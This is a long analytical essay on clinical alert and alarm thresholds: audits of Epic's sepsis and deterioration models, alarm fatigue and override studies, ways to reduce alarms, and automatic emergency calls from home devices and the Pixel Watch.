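At the lower thresholds, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and caught only 66 fewer of about 14,000 deteriorations. Edelson and Churpek earn patent royalties from eCART, so independent replication would be useful. But they have no such stake in NEWS, which also caught more deteriorations than the Epic and Rothman scores at these thresholds.

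The comparison may be slightly unfair to those two, because they ran live and staff could act on them, while the researchers calculated the other four from the records afterwards. But the ranking was similar at the hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and those that didn't. The Epic index did not do unusually badly at Yale, either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven outside studies of the index. It ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't in 79% of pairs, close to the 80% in Epic's own figures.

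### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis prediction model performed much worse in an external audit than Epic had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan, at a time when hundreds of American hospitals were using the model. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without in 63% of pairs, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic reported.

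Epic disputed the study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the billing codes it used were too imprecise. Still, Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. Patel and colleagues' pooled figure for the model is 65%, and individual hospitals ranged from 54% to 72%.

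In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same sensitivity. The second version is an improvement, but most of its alerts are still false.

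The score needed to flag 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score then. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning in about 42% of cases there.

The measured accuracy of alerts also depends on whether the audit counts patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently at three hospitals around Boston, with a threshold of 25. When they counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of alerts were right. When they checked the score every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one.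 A patient whose score stays high for two days without sepsis counts as one false alert under the first method and dozens under the second. A hospital that adds flagged patients to a watch list can reasonably use the first figure, but one that pages a team for every alert needs the second.

Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but can hide useful ones. In the same audit, muting brought the model's ranking close to chance, probably because patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alert that silenced the next one.

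The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, also in Boston. Under the definition Epic used for training, 11.4% of patients flagged at a threshold of 9 had sepsis. The share was lower under Medicare's definition (6.8%) and the one used in public health surveillance (5.9%), though the three figures don't all use the same threshold. No threshold brought the share above 50%.

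### Alerts about patients already in treatment

Suppose a score flags 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already started antibiotics for 45 of those 60 before the alert. An audit would report a sensitivity of 60%, although the score flagged only 15 patients whom doctors weren't already treating.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by evaluating Epic's original model three times, each time excluding later predictions.

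| Predictions counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 79% | 16% | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 62% |
| Also before staff ordered any test or treatment for it | 20% | 5% | 47% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so by the last count, an alert was about as informative as picking a patient at random. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly detected the doctors' suspicions.

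The last count may understate the model's usefulness. Early in a stay the model has less data to work with, and a doctor who orders a lactate test on a vague suspicion might still benefit from an alert an hour later. But the 2021 audit found a similar result. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

The new version holds up better. At the four health systems, its ranking accuracy fell by one to three percentage points when Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, and the median true alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign. Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they excluded predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but ranking accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when they excluded those made after the first lactate test.

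An alert that comes before the official onset of sepsis may still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. In Tuttle and colleagues' audit, the median true alert came two hours before onset.

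### Alerts that change the outcome

When a response team prevents a deterioration, an audit can count the correct alert as false. Suppose 100 patients reach the alert threshold, 30 of them would deteriorate without help, and the team prevents half of these deteriorations. An audit then finds 15 deteriorations among 100 alerts, so the measured positive predictive value is 15% instead of 30%. If another 10 patients deteriorate without an alert, the measured sensitivity also falls, from 75% to 60%. If a manager raised the threshold because of these figures, some patients who would benefit from the team's help would no longer receive it.

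*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model is no use for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it. If acting on the predictions had changed what happened to patients, the predicted risks would no longer match the outcomes. The paper also shows that a harmful model can still rank patients well by risk. For example, if doctors withhold intensive care from patients whom a score marks as hopeless, more of them die, and the score looks accurate.

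Live sepsis alerts can also cause the diagnosis they predict. The usual definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a false alert that leads a doctor to order both may be counted as correct. Similarly, a deterioration alert that prompts a transfer to intensive care causes the event it predicted. Staff saw the alerts in the four-system audit, so its figures may slightly overstate the alerts' accuracy. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the switch, which is some reassurance, but the old version had also been sending alerts before then.

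The silent audits in Boston avoid both problems, but a hospital can run one only before it turns the alerts on or after it turns them off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose using causal inference to estimate what would have happened without the response. Withholding a small random share of alerts would measure this more directly, if an ethics board allowed it.

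### When the same score stops meaning the same risk

Suppose 10 in 100 patients with a score of 60 deteriorate, and staff consider a miss ten times as bad as a needless visit. Alerts are worthwhile when the risk is above 9.1%, so an alert at 60 is justified. The hospital then starts admitting patients with a chronic lung disease that raises their score without putting them in much danger, and only 5 in 100 patients at 60 deteriorate. An alert at the same score now does more harm than good.

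*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's original model as Covid-19 changed the mix of patients, with the threshold fixed at 6. Three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%). Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634 (21%). The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Nobody checked how many of the extra alerts were right, and many may have been, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study is therefore clear evidence that workload can change while the threshold stays the same, but it doesn't show that the model's calibration had drifted.

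In more stable periods, the evidence is mixed. Dutta and colleagues found no weekly decline over almost six months. At the hospital in Wigan, Joshi and colleagues tested a new score whose red alerts had a positive predictive value of 60% in the first three months and 39% over the full eleven. They describe the performance as consistent, which seems to overstate its stability. But the first figure is based on roughly a dozen correctly flagged deteriorations, and NEWS2's value also fell, from 16% to 11%. Because NEWS2 has a fixed formula, a change in the patients probably explains much of both declines.

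Bertsimas and colleagues plan to retrain their warning index every six months. Retraining changes which patients get a given score, so staff need to recheck the threshold each time.

### One threshold for young and old

Even on a single day, the same threshold can work very differently for different patients. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for everyone and split their results by age.

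| Age | Share with sepsis | Sensitivity | False alerts among patients without sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

The model missed about two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis and falsely flagged about a third of the oldest patients without it. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays but about 60% of the false alerts.

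A lower threshold for young patients might help, since their alerts are right more often. However, the hospital would first need to know the risk of the young patients just below the threshold, and there were only 54 cases in this group. For the oldest patients, the main problem is that the model ranks them less accurately (it orders 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 87% for the youngest), and moving the threshold can't fix that.

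Differences by sex and race were smaller. Wong and colleagues' 2026 audit found that performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no other major differences, and Tuttle and colleagues found similar results across racial groups. But both audits identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders, and a fairness check based on treatment records can't detect whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group. If doctors at a hospital missed it more often in Black patients, some of those patients would never get antibiotics, and the audit would count them as not having had sepsis.

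### How hospitals choose

Many hospitals start from the vendor's suggestion. For the original sepsis model, Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. For the new version, Epic suggests 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to the hospital. That number is only a starting point, because the threshold that detected 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

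Wigan chose its thresholds mainly to limit the number of alerts. A threshold of 20 on its new score would have performed about as well as a NEWS2 of 7, but Joshi and colleagues rejected it because too many alerts would have been false. They set amber alerts at 50 and red alerts at 80. Over eleven months, amber alerts detected 17% of deteriorations and red alerts 12%, while NEWS2 detected 32%. Missing so many is acceptable only because the hospital still uses NEWS2. The new alerts therefore add to the old ones, and the total will fall only if staff respond less to a high NEWS2 on its own.

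Bertsimas and colleagues tried out thresholds in practice and adjusted them in response to daily feedback until the physicians agreed. One resulting cut-off, a 6% risk of deterioration within a day, caught 85% of deteriorations but also flagged 44% of the daily assessments that were not followed by deterioration. A 6% cut-off implies, by the formula for treatment thresholds, that missing a patient who could have been helped is about 16 times as bad as a needless alert. The feedback also revealed that the index kept producing high-risk alerts for patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, because the model had not properly accounted for their wishes. No accuracy figure would have shown this error. But daily feedback probably pushes thresholds up over time, since a physician notices every false alert and may never hear about a patient the software missed.

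Dutta and colleagues' methods included a statistical rule that chooses the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. If a percentage point of each counts the same, the number of extra false alerts the rule accepts to catch one more case depends on how common sepsis is. It accepts up to 33 when 2.9% of patients have sepsis, as in their whole sample, but only 9 when 10% do, as among patients admitted through the emergency department. Nobody at the hospital had decided that missing a case was less serious in the second group. It would be better to agree first on how many false alerts are acceptable to catch one more case, convert that number into a risk, and then use the local audit to find the score at which patients actually have that risk.

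## Studies of alarm fatigue and overrides

An audit counts a true alert as a catch whether or not anyone answers it. Staff who have had many needless alerts may answer the next one late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue, so the false alerts a hospital accepts can also lead staff to miss some true ones. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes an American patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing.

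### The number of alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the stored traces and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient set off 45% of these alarms. That patient's heartbeat was faint in the limb leads, so the software missed beats and reported that the heart had slowed or stopped, although a chest lead picked up the beats well enough. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

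The average also combines kinds of alarm with very different false alarm rates. Only 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes, were false. Accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment, had 28 times as many alarms, and 95% of them were false.

### Accurate alarms that need no action

The San Francisco monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device was already ending each episode. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter episodes. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, three of whom had do-not-resuscitate orders.

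Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, counted valid and actionable alarms separately at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the child's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable.

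Even with perfect sensors, most of these alarms would not have been worth acting on. If the monitors had never misread a child, the share worth acting on would have risen from 13% to 17% in intensive care and to 2.6% on the ward. To remove the rest, someone has to decide which correctly measured changes don't need an alarm. The San Francisco hospital had done the opposite with accelerated ventricular rhythm, changing the manufacturer's setting from a silent message to an audible warning.

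### How people respond

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The others answered either all of the alarms or none.

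Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a bad strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of all alarms, they miss three-quarters of the true ones on average. The experimenters set the reliability themselves, so the study is good evidence that unreliable alarms cause people to respond less, although the participants were students without patients and missed alarms harmed no one.

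Bonafide and colleagues looked for the same effect in real nurses. They filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come or look in after a potentially critical alarm. The table gives the modelled response times.

| Needless alarms from the same child in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
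| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for this association. The study was too small to adjust for how ill the children were or how busy the nurses were, and a nurse may respond slowly because she is helping another patient. She may also have good reason to wait if she was in the room five minutes earlier and knows that the child keeps kicking off the sensor.

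A larger video study at the same hospital, covering 100 children and 38 nurses over 551 hours, supports the kinder explanation. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide, who led both studies, took this as a sign that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

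I would be wrong to lean too hard on 50 alarms, though.

The definition of an actionable alarm may also explain some of the speed. If the researchers judged alarms as they had in the earlier study, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse came quickly and did something, while a problem that passed before anyone arrived would not count.

Text alerts in medical records show a similar pattern. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier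 one for the same patient.

These comparisons are between clinicians, so they don't prove that the extra reminders caused the overrides. Clinicians who get many reminders tend to have sicker patients, and a reminder about a routine test may rightly be the lowest priority in a visit about chest pain. Clinicians are also likely to answer a repeated reminder the same way because their original reason still applies. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode later copies of it 88% of the time, compared with 52% after accepting it.

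Ancker and colleagues also checked whether people get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders over time, and only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and an earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If overload is the main problem, a hospital should send fewer alerts, while redesigning an old alert to look new would help only if familiarity is the problem.

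### A threshold that allows for fatigue

Slower responses to later alarms are part of C, the harm of a false alarm, but they can be counted separately. Suppose that each false alarm lowers, by an amount d, the chance that staff answer the next real one. The average loss is then d times B, the benefit of answering a real emergency. If C covers only the other harms, the monitor should act when

p > (C + dB) / (B + C + dB).

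The earlier invented values of B = 50 and C = 1 gave a threshold of 2.0%. If each false alarm lowers the chance of a response by one percentage point, dB is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 1.5/51.5, or 2.9%. If the drop is five points, the threshold is 6.5%.

The amended formula also sets a minimum threshold. In the original, the threshold falls towards zero as B grows, so a designer could justify almost any number of false alarms by assuming a terrible enough emergency. With d at one percentage point, the amended threshold never falls below about 1%, because a worse emergency increases both the benefit of catching this one and the harm if tired staff ignore the next.

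With full probability matching, fatigue can reverse the choice between two cut-offs. In the Yale data, a NEWS cut-off of 5 produced 3,177 alerts per 10,000 patients, and 387 of them (12%) were for patients who deteriorated. Staff who answered a random 12% of alerts would reach 47 of those patients. A cut-off of 7 produced 1,419 alerts, 310 of them (22%) for patients who deteriorated, and staff who answered a random 22% would reach 68. The higher cut-off would therefore help more patients with fewer needless visits, whatever the values of B and C.

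The Philadelphia nurses' quick responses suggest that real staff don't choose at random, so this is an extreme case. A hospital can check how close it is to that extreme by measuring the share of real alerts that staff answer at each cut-off. The lower cut-off reaches more patients only if its share is more than about 80% of the higher one's, since 310 is about 80% of 387.

The value of d probably depends on how much information an alert gives the person who receives it. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, the text to the nurse's phone gave a room number and the word "monitor". A nurse could not tell a stopped heart from a loose sensor without going to look or relying on what she already knew about the child. The New Jersey texts gave the main reason for the alert, which provided some basis for choosing.

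Fatigue also carries over from one device to another. A nurse who has just answered ten false alarms from a bed sensor may be slower to answer the heart monitor, but the bed sensor company's accuracy figures won't include that delay. Only the hospital can add up the alarms from all its devices, so it should not let each vendor set a threshold separately.

### What an override shows

An override is a person's decision to dismiss an alert or act against it. Ancker and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the clinicians were right.

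Suppose that 10 of 100 drug alerts warn of real danger. A clinician with perfect judgement accepts those 10 and overrides the other 90. A clinician who accepts 10 alerts to match the share that are real, but picks them at random, has the same 90% override rate and on average misses nine of the 10 dangerous prescriptions.

Someone has to read the records to tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Ancker and colleagues describe a 2011 study of warfarin alerts in which expert reviewers did this. The only factor associated with an inappropriate override was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This finding is more useful to a hospital than an override rate because it links less important alerts to bad decisions. However, the association may not be causal, since patients who set off many alerts at once may also be harder to treat.

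Many other overrides are correct because the clinician has information the software lacks. For instance, a patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, so a warning at each renewal adds nothing. Nearly a third of the drug alerts in New York were repeats for the same patient within a year. Ancker and colleagues did not review individual overrides, and they warn that lowering the override rate might not reduce the number of wrong overrides.

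A low override rate can be just as misleading. Staff may accept alerts because the alerts are good or because refusing them is difficult, as it was with the near-hard stop on warfarin at Pennsylvania.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, describes this kind of pressure in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (early 2026). A few years earlier, a sepsis alert had flashed for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not clear the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, citing the alert. A doctor who overheard them chose a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

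If Hart had obeyed, the hospital's records would have shown a sepsis alert followed by prompt treatment. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment. The alert may have been right about the sepsis, but it would have been a mistake to base the treatment on the alert alone. This is a reason to record overrides of the treatment separately from overrides of the diagnosis.

Clinicians can also stop paying attention to alerts without feeling tired. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that staff didn't rely on the alerts in their record system because the alerts were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Those alerts would have scored well in a survey that measured only fatigue.

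Hospitals could treat overrides as evidence by reviewing a random sample. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers read 100 overrides and find none that were wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. A typical clinician in the New York study received around 1,000 drug alerts a year and overrode nearly all of them, so a 3% error rate would mean about 30 wrong overrides a year. Reviewers should also read some accepted alerts, or they will miss the ones that should have been overridden.

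### Fewer alarms without more missed emergencies

Switching alarms off is an easy way to reduce them, but showing that patients come to no harm is harder, and few studies are designed to do that.

Mobilisation alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) reports a randomised trial that reduced their use and counted falls. On wards that had used the alarms heavily, cutting back was non-inferior to usual care, meaning that any increase in falls was smaller than a limit the researchers had set. The result for removing the alarms altogether was uncertain. When the alarms were gone, fewer patients reported that alarms disturbed their sleep, but their sleep was no better overall.

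Adjusting limits to the patient also looks promising. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a constantly irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The monitor's upper limit was 130, and it produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 and showing a silent message for the irregular rhythm, which was already known, would have prevented most of them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% cut needless alarms by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety. The study was not randomised, and serious events are rare enough that a small study could easily miss an increase.

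But someone has to make those adjustments. At the Philadelphia hospital, a nurse needed a doctor's order to change a limit. In San Francisco, staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Without that setting, the monitors could misclassify paced beats as accelerated ventricular rhythm and sound a false alarm.

Delays can remove many more alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those. But we can't tell from an alarm's length whether it mattered, and a baby whose oxygen repeatedly drops for 20 seconds may need help. A monitor with a delay could count short drops and sound an alarm when they become frequent. As with defibrillators, the right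 delay depends on the emergency.

Changing the defaults once may not be enough to reduce alarm fatigue. In a pilot project, staff in an intensive care unit added a ten-second delay to the oxygen alarm and turned off several rhythm alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that these changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue, but the staff had also made two limits stricter, which would tend to produce more alarms.

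Another approach is to pause after each alert. The Duke Institute of Health Innovation describes a deterioration model that recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages a nurse if the risk is too high. Without a pause, a patient who stayed above the threshold for six hours would cause 18 pages. The software therefore waits six hours after each page. Duke lengthened the wait from four hours after feedback from the nurses, and the main hospital's team now gets 8.7 pages a day. Duke's earlier automated version of NEWS had tired the nurses without reducing deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care. As of April 2026, Duke was still studying whether the new model does better.

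A pause can also hide a useful alert, as muting probably did in the Boston audit. A hospital could reduce that danger by interrupting the pause when risk rises markedly, so that it silences only alerts that repeat the same information.

More selective software also reduces alarms, but this can be partly because it misses real problems. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared three kinds of alarm in 526 acutely ill patients treated at home. The last column below shows the study's alarm rates multiplied by the share of alarms that were clinically useful.

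| Alarm | Alarms per 1,000 patient-hours | Share useful | Useful alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 132 | 7.3% | 9.6 |
| NEWS | 5 | 24.7% | 1.2 |
| Machine learning | 32 | 18.1% | 5.8 |

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) produced 96% fewer alarms than fixed limits, but also about 87% fewer useful ones. Machine learning kept about 60% of the useful alarms while producing a quarter as many alarms overall. Several useful alarms may concern the same event, so both methods could have missed far fewer events than useful alarms. The company Biofourmis funded the study.

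Hospitals can also try to improve how staff respond to alarms instead of improving the alarms themselves. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), intensive care nurses who used a simple reminder tool answered alarms 15% to 23% faster. This helps when an alarm is important, but it also means that nurses hurry to more unimportant alarms.

### Who hears the alarm

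Nurses interviewed by Scientific American objected more to having to answer alarms without knowing why they had gone off than to the number of alarms. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said its alerts reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and that nurses had usually noticed the sickest patients before the device did. The hospital dropped the device after about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

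Her experience fits the wider research on wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, includes 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. In some hospitals, staff who were worn out by alarms had deliberately disabled them.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That rate is very good by the standards of the audits. But Mitchell complained that hospital policy made bedside staff check every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams. Requiring staff to respond prevents ignored alerts, but it raises C whenever the nurse has something more urgent to do.

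*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a similar interruption. While a nurse is checking on one patient, a remote nurse whose name and location she never learns sends an alert directing her to another room. The interrupted nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so the scene illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it is.

Later that month, a hospital's plan to replace the technicians who relay alarms to nurses caused a dispute in Springfield, Ohio. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Springfield News-Sun, reports that Mercy Health's hospital there will replace dozens of telemetry technicians. According to Mercy Health's job listing, *Telemetry Tech*, they watch the heart monitors, interpret the rhythms and report changes. Their union, an SEIU district, told a local television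 station that it was meeting administrators about what would happen to the workers. A patient's relative wrote online that nurses expected more work.

Wilkins describes the replacement as AI, while the hospital's statement mentions only "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to bring information closer to the bedside. How many alarms the new system passes on matters more to the nurses than what it is called. A technician who recognises that a patient is brushing his teeth can dismiss the alarm before it reaches a nurse. If software sends the alarm straight to a nurse's phone, she has to judge it herself, perhaps from another patient's room.

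The Philadelphia hospital had no technicians reviewing alarms during the first video study, in 2012 and 2013. Most alarms went to the nurses' phones, and 1% of those on the ward were actionable. Technicians might not have helped, though, because they add a step before the nurse hears about a real emergency, and people who watch screens all day can get alarm fatigue too. Mercy Health could test its plan by running the new system alongside the technicians for a few weeks and comparing how many alarms each would send to a nurse and how soon she would learn of the dangerous ones.

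## Automatic emergency calls from homes and wrists

At home no nurse or technician is listening for an alarm, so a person in trouble usually has to call for help. Many people don't, even when they have a call button. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. In 141 falls, someone with a call alarm was alone and couldn't get up without help, and in 113 of those falls (80%) the person didn't use the alarm. In 38 falls, someone with an alarm was on the floor for over an hour, and in 37 of those the person made no call.

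Some people tried to call for help or were unable to. One man's pendant didn't work after a power cut. Another person had put the pendant on the bedside table before undressing, and lay on the floor all night until someone came to deliver a newspaper. Others chose not to call. One woman was wearing her alarm but didn't use it "for fear of being taken into hospital", then spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to an armchair. Another person found it annoying to need help.

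An automatic call would bring help to the person who couldn't reach the pendant, but it would also go against the wishes of the woman who feared the hospital. Fleming and Brayne collected reasons as quotations and didn't count them, so we can't tell from their study what share of people would refuse. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long time on the floor, which suggests that many of the people who lay there longest were unable to call. The 80% figure for unused alarms exaggerates the need for automation, because 62 of the 113 unused alarms were in care homes and hospitals, where staff usually found the person within an hour.

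### From a lost pulse to an emergency call

A person in cardiac arrest passes out within seconds, too soon to press an emergency button. Google's Pixel Watch can make the call instead. It checks for a pulse by shining green light into the wrist and measuring how much comes back, which varies with each heartbeat. The table combines an account by two of the developers, Shah and Sunshine's *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (2025), with Google's user instructions, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025).

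| Stage | What the watch does | What stops it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Notices a sudden drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still, estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, then looks for a weak pulse with stronger light and other wavelengths | A pulse or movement | Up to 20 seconds |
| Check-in | Vibrates and asks if the wearer is OK | A tap, a pulse or a movement of the wrist | 15 seconds |
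| Countdown | Keeps vibrating and adds a loud sound | Only a tap on the screen | 20 seconds |
| Call | Plays the emergency operator a message with the location | The wearer or a bystander can tap to speak | Until someone hangs up |

The watch stops accepting movement as an answer in the countdown, perhaps because an unconscious person's arm can still jerk.

The check-in and countdown delay the call by 35 seconds. Shah and Sunshine estimate that each minute without resuscitation reduces the chance of survival by 7–10%, so the delay reduces it by about 4–6%. Users cancel over 98% of the prompts, according to the summary from the American regulator, the FDA (2025), which cleared the feature that February. The delay is well worth accepting, because it avoids nearly all the false calls and loses about a twentieth of the benefit.

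The feature is off by default, so someone who doesn't want resuscitation can leave it off. Google also tells some people not to use it, including anyone under 22 and anyone whose doctor has found a high risk of sudden cardiac death, for instance from coronary artery disease. The high-risk group is the most likely to need the call. Excluding them is cautious, since Google hasn't tested the feature on them, but it makes real emergencies rarer among the remaining wearers and so lowers the share of calls that are real.

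### How many of the calls would be real

Waiting for enough watch wearers to have a cardiac arrest would be impractical, so the developers simulated arrests by cutting off the blood supply to volunteers' arms with a tourniquet. They had first recorded wrist signals from patients whose hearts doctors briefly stopped to test implanted defibrillators, and found that the tourniquet produced a similar signal. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the watch detected 67% of the simulated arrests (95% confidence interval 64% to 70%). In the FDA summary, sensitivity was 64.5% after allowing for simulated collapses. The watch would therefore miss about a third of real arrests even if they were as easy to detect as the simulated ones.

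In two studies of everyday wear, Shah and colleagues found one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years. At that rate, a million watches worn all year would place about 46,000 unintended calls, or 126 a day.

But the rate rests on a single call. Shah and Sunshine report one errant call in over 21 person-years. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from one call per 856 user-years to one per 3.9, or between about 1,200 and 257,000 calls a year from a million wearers. Google's instructions give one false call in 7.75 user-years for one study alone, which would mean 129,000 calls a year. This is presumably the same call, counted over less wearing time. The instructions also express this result as a specificity of 99.965% per day, which sounds close to perfect even though it implies about as many calls.

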